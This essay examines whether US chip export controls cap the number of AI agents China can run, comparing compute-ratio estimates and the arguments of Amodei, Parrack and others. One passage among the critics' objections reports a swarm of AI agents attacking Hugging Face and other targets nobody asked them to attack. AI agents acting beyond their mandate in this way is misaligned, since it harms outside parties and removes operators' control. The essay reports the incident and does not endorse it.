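# The size of a nation's deployable AI workforce as the stake in chip export controls

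## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI chips are the processors that companies use to build and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. One view is that these controls in effect limit the number of AI workers a country can have, because running more AI systems at the same time takes more chips, and that the size of this workforce will decide economic and military advantage. Some of the workers would do research on AI itself, so the country with more of them might pull further ahead.

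In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage in compute (computing capacity from AI chips, measured by amount and type of chip) at about nine to one. Parrack infers that the US could field roughly nine times as many AI workers as China, civilian and military, even if Chinese models were just as good. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for a version of the same view. RAND, a US policy research institute, had already distinguished model quality from chip supply in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). It expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and located the real US advantage in the total stock of chips.

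Parrack's figure of nine is an estimate of the compute ratio, which is US AI compute divided by the AI compute available to Chinese firms. How much we can conclude from such a ratio depends on what chips do while a model is working.

### Models, copies and the chips they occupy

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. Training is the computation that produces the weights. An algorithm runs through enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a question or do a piece of work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) similarly divides the life of an AI system into a development phase, when training takes up most of the computation, and a deployment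 phase, when many copies of the model can run.

A trained model's weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and one person's use of it takes nothing away from another's. Sastry and colleagues classify data, algorithms and trained models as goods of this kind, which makes all three hard to control. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that a government can stop at a border.

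A model file does no work until chips load it into memory and run it. In a count of workers, a copy means one running instance of a model, and each copy takes up memory and chip time that other copies could have used.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI, worked through one case in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), that of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights that anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights fill about 500 gigabytes of the rack's 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. The rack needs to hold them only once, because all the copies of the model running on it share them. Each copy also needs its own store of intermediate results for the text it has handled so far, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. (A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes, and is the usual measure of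 AI work.) The model reads its input tokens all together but writes its output one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the weights again, once for all the copies, and also fetch every copy's own store.

Because of sharing, the first few hundred copies take few extra resources to run. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, each further copy raises the rack's total output until about 870 are running. Past that point the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, and another copy only slows down the others. The rack's total work per second therefore has a sharp limit, although the number of copies it can run does not.

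An agent is a copy that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person directing each step. "AI workers" usually means agents, and a country's AI workforce is the number of agents it can keep working at once with the chips available to it. Agents take a lot of computing resources to run because they have to keep a long text in memory during a task, including documents, code and the results of earlier steps. At 128,000 tokens, the store for one copy of Kimi K2.6 grows to about 4.5 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimated how much output all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 (roughly 40% of total AI compute) could produce with this model. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests and 500 million, a fortieth as many, for requests of 128,000 tokens.

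Models that reason at length before they answer occupy chips for longer. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with the analysts Lennart Heim and Chris Miller, gives the example of a model that used to answer in one second but may now take ten, during which the computing resources are unavailable to other users. The number of AI workers that a fixed stock of chips can support therefore depends on the size of the model, the length of the tasks and how much the model writes while doing them.

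### A common unit for chips

Chips differ too much for a simple count to be very useful. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an estimate of 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025. The ratio is about three to one, but CSIS added that the gap in compute was larger.

The usual remedy is to express every chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, is:

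H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

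The H100-equivalent measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory, but how fast a chip writes tokens depends heavily on how fast it can fetch data from memory, as the Kimi example showed. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts the same as the H100 in this unit. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the two chips have the same processor die, but the H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of newer memory where the H100 has five.

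Jason Li of Epoch AI has built an alternative measure, described in *Inference Performance Index* (2026), that also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. If one country's chips are better suited to inference than the other's, the ratio of their H100-equivalents will differ from the ratio of their AI workers.

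### What the export controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the first of the current controls on October 7, 2022. Exporters have since needed a license to send China chips above a set level of performance, or computers that contain them, and the Bureau reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. The same rule covers certain equipment for making advanced chips, which limits China's ability to produce its own. The Bureau cited surveillance and Chinese military modernization, including weapons design and autonomous systems, as its reasons. American Action Forum, a policy institute, recounts that Washington later worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment and extended the controls to remote access (renting chips in a data center in another country), most recently in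 a rule of November 2026.

The idea that export controls limit the size of a country's AI workforce gained force as inference took up more chips. In the ChinaTalk interview, Miller asked whether the rationale for the controls had shifted, since two years earlier discussion had focused mainly on training. If the controls are meant to keep a rival from training a leading model, they fail once the rival trains or steals one. But they can still serve to limit how many copies the rival runs, because even a stolen model needs chips.

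### Five links from chips to a lasting lead

The view joins five separate claims:

1. Chips allow copies. A country with more AI compute can run more agents at once.
2. Copies are labor. An agent does work for which an employer would otherwise need a person.
3. Labor produces output and military strength. More agents make a country richer and harder to defeat.
4. Some of that labor improves AI itself. Agents that do AI research bring better models sooner.
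5. The resulting lead lasts. The country that is ahead stays ahead, or moves further ahead.

The following sections describe who holds the view and then test the links in this order. An analyst can accept some links and reject others, and a ninefold lead in chips can become a quite different ratio at later links.

The nine-to-one ratio can already rise or fall at the first link. Developers divide their chips among research, training and inference, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists separately, and only the chips used for inference run workers for the rest of the economy. Parrack considers what would happen if China put half of its compute into AI research and development. If China had 1 unit of compute and the US had 9, and the US matched only China's half unit of research, it would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, or seventeen to one. But American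 companies may well want to use far more than that for research. If they used two thirds of their compute for research and training while Chinese companies used one third, the US would have 3 units left against China's 0.67, or four and a half to one.

The second link depends on how good the agents are and how much supervision they need. Nine times as many copies provide nine times as much labor if they can finish comparable tasks without help. If a person has to check each piece of work, the supply of competent checkers limits output, and extra copies sit idle. If the country with more chips also has better models, a ninefold lead in copies understates its lead in labor.

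Whether labor turns into output depends on what else the work requires. Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product, 50 for design work that agents can do and 50 for physical tests that they cannot speed up. Nine times as many agents can cut the design work to about six days at best, so the whole project takes about 56 days and goes 1.8 times as fast. The tests are a bottleneck, an input that AI workers need and cannot replace. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper in favor of tighter controls, warns that China could gain advantages that outweigh a deficit in model intelligence if it adopted near-frontier AI faster and more effectively. Military work may be different. Parrack pictures several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, and numbers might matter more directly in such a contest than in product development, unless one successful attack is enough.

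The fourth link does not depend on the third, because AI research could speed up even in a country whose wider economy was slow to employ agents. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. That is close to the square root of the compute advantage. If the same rule held for a ninefold advantage, research would go about three times as fast.

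The strongest claims concern the last link. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects the country with the most compute to enter a self-reinforcing cycle that makes it increasingly hard for others to catch up. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead in AI. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) said American companies are aiming for AI that replaces large parts of the workforce and improves itself recursively, leading to "runaway advantages". Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same work better. Lohn added that China appears to be pursuing a different goal.

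But AI research produces models and algorithms, which Sastry and colleagues class as easy to share. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights, copy algorithmic secrets or distill American models by training its own on their outputs. Such copying would erase much of the gain from the fourth link. It would not affect the first link, because a copied model still needs chips to run on, and the US could keep a larger AI workforce as long as it had more chips. By contrast, large-scale Chinese chip production would shrink the ratio on which all five links depend.

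## Who argues that AI headcount is the stake, and in what form

Few defenders of chip controls count AI workers. Most argue from the quality of the best model or from the total stock of chips, and the number of workers follows from these if it comes up at all. Their arguments combine three claims:

- **Threshold:** a country needs some minimum number of chips to build very capable AI at all.
- **Ratio:** a country's advantage depends on how many AI workers it can run for each one that its rival can run.
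- **Compounding:** a lead in chips or in AI produces the means to widen itself.

The three can lead to different conclusions about the same chip sale. Suppose the United States had 9 million chips and China had 1 million, and American companies made and sold China another million. The sale would let China build AI that it could not have built before if the threshold were 2 million, but not if it were 5 million. In both cases, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. If leads compound, the date of the sale matters too, because China could build on chips that arrive early.

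### The country of geniuses

The best-known description of a large AI workforce is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The chips that trained such a model could run millions of copies of it, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. The copies could do unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

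He has since given several sizes for the country. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), he told the host to imagine 10 million people who were all Nobel-winning polymaths. By January 2026 the number was 50 million in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (Fortune, 2026), and he spoke of 100 million at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. These numbers all fit the 2024 definition, because a million copies working at 10 times human speed would do as much in a day as 10 million people, and at 100 times human speed as much as 100 million. But each number is for a single imagined country, and none is a comparison of an American workforce with a Chinese one.

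Amodei also did not expect results to grow in proportion to the number of geniuses. In the 2024 essay he used the economic idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding one more unit of an input while the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He listed several things that could limit even a very intelligent workforce, including the time experiments take, missing data and laws on clinical trials. He expected these limits to be heavy at first and to ease as the AI found ways around them.

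His estimates therefore differ by field. In biology, he thinks major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. In particle physics, where accelerators supply too little data to choose between theories, he doubts that even superintelligent researchers would do drastically better. If he is right, a country with nine times as many AI workers would gain a great deal in some fields and very little in others.

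### Millions of chips

In the 2024 essay, Amodei also proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, partly by denying adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would use its AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. He and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, later called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025).

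Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and had apparently cost much less to train. Many people concluded that the controls had failed or no longer mattered. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the most careful statement of his case.

He guesses that better methods cut the cost of training a model to a given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. Companies spend the savings on training smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much. DeepSeek's low costs roughly fit this trend, so he does not take them as a sign that the most capable models will soon need fewer chips.

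Amodei estimates that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expects several American companies to have the chips, but whether China has them would depend on export controls. He describes two possible worlds. In the "bipolar" world, both countries have such AI, and he thinks China could still pull ahead because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. In the "unipolar" world, only the United States and its allies have it, at least for a time.

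This is a threshold claim. Amodei never counts copies in the essay, and the chips matter because they produce the model. The two essays together do imply a headcount. If the chips that train a model can also run millions of copies of it, a country that crosses the threshold gets a workforce along with the model. A country that stole or distilled the model would still need the chips to run the copies. In a footnote, Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek distilled Western models.

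He also thinks controls can work because the threshold is so large. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. A government may miss a purchase of that size, but a million chips at the same price would cost $20 billion, and he thinks even $10 billion is hard to hide. In a later case, according to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At $20,000 a chip, that would be at most 125,000 chips, well short of a million.

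However, Amodei's own figure for falling costs implies that a threshold mostly delays a rival. Suppose China had a fixed stock of compute one ninth the size of America's and learned of each new method as soon as American companies did. If costs fell fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, China could repeat an American training run after about 19 months, when it would cost a ninth as much. The unipolar world would then end unless something made the lead last. Amodei suggests that AI could help to build smarter AI, which might make a temporary lead durable, but he says it is unclear whether the unipolar world would last.

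### What the lead is for

When Schneider asked Amodei how he reconciled export controls with his worries about an AI race, Amodei gave a second reason for wanting a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front, but if the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the gap without requiring American companies to go faster.

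Amodei's argument in the interview depends heavily on his timetable. He accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If powerful AI does not arrive until 2040, the controls might help create a strong Chinese chip industry before there is an AI workforce to limit.

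He was fairly relaxed about remote access at that point, since the owner of a data center can cut off a customer at once, although he wanted large-scale access stopped eventually. By September 2026 he was asking Washington to crack down on it (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The change is sensible if the aim is to limit a workforce, because a Chinese company that rents chips abroad can run as many copies on them as if it owned them.

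### From a possible lead to a durable one

Anthropic's position hardened during 2025 and 2026. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the US decision to allow exports of advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*.

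Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028*, then stated the compounding claim without the earlier hedge. More compute lets a company run more experiments, and the experiments yield better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. The cycle speeds up as models take over more of the research. Anthropic also describes a political cycle, in which a commanding lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who then extend the lead.

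Anthropic's paper measures the lead in months of model quality. It names four fronts of competition and ranks intelligence first, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. Compute matters on every front, partly because companies need it to serve their users, but Anthropic does not estimate how many agents either country could run. The paper comes closest to a headcount argument in discussing repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and Anthropic fears that AI could do this work on a much larger scale.

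The paper's account of the recent past doesn't fit the compounding claim well. Anthropic says the compute gap appears to be widening, yet it puts American models only "at least several months" ahead. If compute compounded reliably, the gap between models should have widened too. Anthropic attributes the narrow lead to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and it thinks stopping these practices could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That may be right, but it means a lead in chips compounds only if the US can also keep its discoveries from spreading.

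By the autumn, Amodei wanted to slow the cycle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay's passage on China, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills to restrict China further.

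These essays return to the reasoning of the ChinaTalk interview. A lead gives the democracies time to work on safety, as long as that work doesn't take more time than the lead provides. A company that wants to limit AI self-improvement at home cannot also count on the full compounding effect of self-improvement to stay ahead of China. It needs an advantage that lasts while research slows down, and having more AI workers is an obvious candidate.

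### The ratio stated outright

Parrack makes this argument in the Forethought report of October 2026. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. Parrack argues that the US can accept slower research because its lead in models is only a few months while its lead in compute is several years. The ninefold advantage in AI workers would remain even if Chinese models caught up.

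Research would not have to stop during a slowdown. A US company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could match the counterpart's compute for research with 29% of its chips, or use twice as much with 57%, and use the rest for deployment, safety work and protection against theft. Parrack also considers the risk that export controls fail during the slowdown, which would shrink the US advantage.

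Other think tanks hold parts of this position. RAND's 2025 analysis makes a claim about the ratio of one country's chips to the other's. The same ratio would apply to AI workers if each chip supported the same number of workers in both countries. The CNAS report from the same year is mainly about compounding.

| Source | Threshold | Ratio | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Yes, at millions of chips | No | Possible |
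| RAND, 2025 | No | Yes, in chips | Not central |
| CNAS, 2025 | Not central | In compute | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Partly: talent and data count for nothing without enough compute | In compute, with no count of workers | Yes |
| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Not central | No; the lead is a stock of time | A danger that needs a limit |
| Parrack, October 2026 | No | Yes, in workers | Possible, but the argument does not need it |

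Parrack's version is the easiest to test, because Parrack gives a number and says what it counts. It also makes the largest assumption about equality, that Chinese and American copies need about the same compute and do about the same amount of work.

### Commercial interests

Anthropic sells access to AI models and competes with Chinese companies that do the same. Stan reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed this out after the September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that when Amodei proposed to slow the American race, Anthropic was leading it, preparing to sell shares to the public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

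In January 2025, Amodei wrote that he would not focus on whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his. But he told Schneider that Anthropic's main competitors are whoever releases strong models, and tighter chip controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to do that. However, Anthropic has turned away some business. Chhabra testified that since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions.

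Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it makes the chips and loses sales when Washington blocks them. Semafor noted in 2025 that Anthropic's support for stronger controls put it at odds with Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia argues that restrictions send Chinese customers to its competitor Huawei. Each company recommends the policy that suits its business, so their estimates of how many chips China has and how fast it will catch up need checking against other sources.

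### What the critics dispute

Stefan Bauschard, who writes on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks the rest of Amodei's argument is missing steps. Different countries may lead in model benchmarks, cyber defense, robotics and factory adoption. An advantage matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. AI-driven drones, for example, also require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and military units.

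The ratio claim partly answers this objection. The number of agents a country can put to work is more concrete than its place on a leaderboard, and in some contests, such as finding and repairing software flaws, agents need few physical inputs. The claim is weaker for drones, which have to be manufactured, and Amodei's scenario of a bipolar world supports Bauschard on this point. If China could win with equal AI because of its industrial base, the number of AI workers does not alone determine who wins.

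Bauschard also objects that Amodei fears AI may escape human control but, when writing about China, assumes it will obey governments. In the September essay, Amodei himself recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He expects that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage. If a country runs nine times as many such agents, nine times as many might misbehave, so it would be wrong to count them all as loyal labor.

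Other critics reject the framing of the contest. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, criticizes the zero-sum belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins. 404 Media replied to the January 2025 essay that the world has more choices than an American or a Chinese AI dystopia. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China could not both have a country of geniuses. Amodei had written that he wanted to deny China military dominance, but that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. Chip limits cannot easily block only the military uses, because the same chips can run AI medical researchers and AI weapons designers. China might get some of the benefits by buying AI services or medicines from abroad, but it would then depend on the countries that restrict its access to chips.

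The claim that an AI lead compounds may be dangerous if Beijing believes it. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A lead that faded within two years would give them less reason to take that risk. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could cut off the supply that the American lead depends on.

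## Counting the chips each country can use

Calculating the compute ratio requires a total for each country, and China's is much harder to get. Chipmakers and American cloud companies publish accounts, but Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and chips in other countries' data centers, and nobody reports either. Published ratios range from about 5:1 to more than 20:1, partly because the facts are uncertain, but in large part because the estimates count different things.

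### Where Chinese companies get their compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources, in H100-equivalents, for chips acquired up to about the end of 2025:

| Source | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
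| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies. Most are chips Nvidia designed to stay just within the US limits at the time, including about 1.5 million H20s sold before April 2025. Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic compute. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, was also roughly 2.8 million.

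Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggling, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. The first took the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in cases from indictments and press investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of gray-market dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000. The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, but it allows anything from 10% to 80%.

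Trade statistics provide a check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis therefore looked at prices. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per server, a price that only AI servers reach. They put the value of these shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026 and estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

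The number of rented chips is the least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk started from known projects, such as a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more a ceiling than a likely value, since Chinese companies would have to be renting over half of the 16 million H100-equivalents that the same analysis assigns to US cloud companies. But no public record rules out several million.

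If we take those 16 million as the American stock and use ChinaTalk's medians, the ratio depends on which Chinese sources we include:

| Chinese compute included | Chinese total | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 1.36 million | 11.7 to 1 |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 8.8 to 1 |
| The same plus rented chips | 2.84 million | 5.3 to 1 |

The last row assumes that all the rented chips belong to American companies and subtracts them from the American total. Differences in smuggling estimates alone could put the ratio in the middle row anywhere from 5.4 to 1, using Epoch AI's high figure, to 9.7 to 1, using its low figure.

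### Installed stock or yearly production

Comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia give far larger ratios. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's, so its total output would provide a little under 4% as much compute. Anthropic cites a similar analysis that puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

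These percentages compare one year's output of two companies. They leave out every chip that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent, and every chip they buy from Huawei's domestic rivals. On the American side, they leave out Google's TPUs. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of these in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Production still matters because much of the stock is new. Quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so recent sales soon outweigh all earlier ones. According to Epoch AI data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the US share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. The stock ratio is therefore likely to rise for a while even if nothing else changes.

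### Processing power or memory

The choice of unit can matter a lot for chips like the H20. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference.

If each H20 counted as one H100, the Chinese total without rented chips would rise from 1.82 million to 3.09 million, and the ratio would drop from 8.8 to 5.2. This overstates the correction, because a fair count would also re-rate the American chips, many of which have faster memory than the H100.

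### Delivered chips or working chips

Chips are unusable until someone installs them and supplies power and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which counts chips from when vendors book the revenue, notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. Governments can also delay their use. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Including them would add a third to ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, although none of them were running agents there.

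Researchers can also estimate chip counts from the data centers that house them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centers. From the size and number of the cooling units, they estimated that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's sales figures, with a four-month lag, to infer which chips were probably inside. Three of the buildings were running, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). The largest American site has about 14 times as many.

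This method helps where owners disclose little, but power is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or roughly 920,000 per gigawatt. If the four Huawei buildings are equally large, the three in use provide about 380,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. China has plentiful electricity but needs more of it for the same amount of AI work.

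At OpenAI's rate, the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that SemiAnalysis reports would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, without cooling and other overheads, the count could be twice that, since a data center draws about double the power of its chips. Both counts are well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis includes most of 2026.

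A power shortage in the United States would lower the ratio of American to Chinese chips in use. If a fifth of American chips were waiting for a power connection while all of China's were running, a ratio of 8.8 in chips delivered would become about 7 in chips running.

### The published estimates side by side

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It uses customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them, and adds the chips that China makes itself. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated the 2024 shares at 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

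| Estimate | What it measures | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | National totals of AI compute | October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Forecast of compute each country can access if the US tightens controls | May 2026 | About 11 to 1 |
| Somala and Bye | One year's output, Nvidia and Huawei | 2026 | About 25 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Where chips ended up, from customs and production data | October 2026 | 7.2 to 1 |
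| ChinaTalk | Compute Chinese companies can use, by adding up sources | About the end of 2025 | 2.8 million of the world's 20 million; at most 6 to 1 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China, from supply-chain and trade data | December 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts; no ratio |
| AI Futures Project | National shares of advanced chips | 2024 | 5 to 1 |

Most of the differences have simple explanations. Epoch AI's ratio of 7.2 is based on where chips are located, and American companies own many chips outside the United States. Counting by owner would raise the American share to about 80% and the ratio to about 8. ChinaTalk's ratio is lower because it includes rented chips, and even 6 to 1 is right only if the United States can use every chip that China can't. The 5 to 1 ratio is two years old.

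Anthropic's ratio of 11 to one is conditional, and its text doesn't name the study behind it. The ratio is close to the 11.7 to one that results from leaving out smuggled and rented chips, the two channels Anthropic wants the US government to close. The match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic's figure is a forecast and the other describes 2025. Parrack's nine to one fits a count that includes smuggled chips but not rented ones. An estimate of how many agents Chinese companies can run today should also include rented chips, which makes five or six to one a better central estimate, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

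### Whose workers the American chips run

A company in Germany may be using a chip in Virginia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 on inference, for around a billion users worldwide. If a third of American inference served foreign customers and all of China's served Chinese ones, a nine-to-one American lead in copies would shrink to six to one in work done for domestic customers.

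Whether to make that deduction depends on what the number is for. An estimate of American output should leave out the work done for the German company, apart from what the company pays, because the company gets the benefit. In a war, the US government might redirect the same chips to American use, and then they should count. The same distinction applies to chips that Chinese companies rent. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The agents running there work for China in peacetime, but the United States could cut off access to them, as its November 2026 rule on remote access begins to do.

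Many American chips run no agents. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world total. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. They could switch some of those chips to agents, but would lose income.

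The United States' chips also have no single owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete with one another, held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This division matters for a large training run or a national research effort, but hardly at all for ordinary work, because agents can do a company's accounts equally well on anyone's chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers two thirds of its compute into one project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. A national lead of five to one then shrinks to two to one or less between the leading projects.

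### Common errors

Adding rented chips to China's total without subtracting them from the owner's total counts them twice, so the countries' totals add up to more than all the chips in the world. With ChinaTalk's median estimate, this error raises the ratio of American to Chinese chips only slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6. If Chinese companies rented 5 million H100-equivalents from American ones, the error would raise the ratio from 1.6 to 2.3.

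Smuggled chips cause the same problem. Epoch AI's ownership data does not assign them to China, so they remain in another owner's total, and an analyst who adds them to China's total has to subtract them from that owner's. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips. A count of American imports that ignores re-exports will include these chips even though they have left the country.

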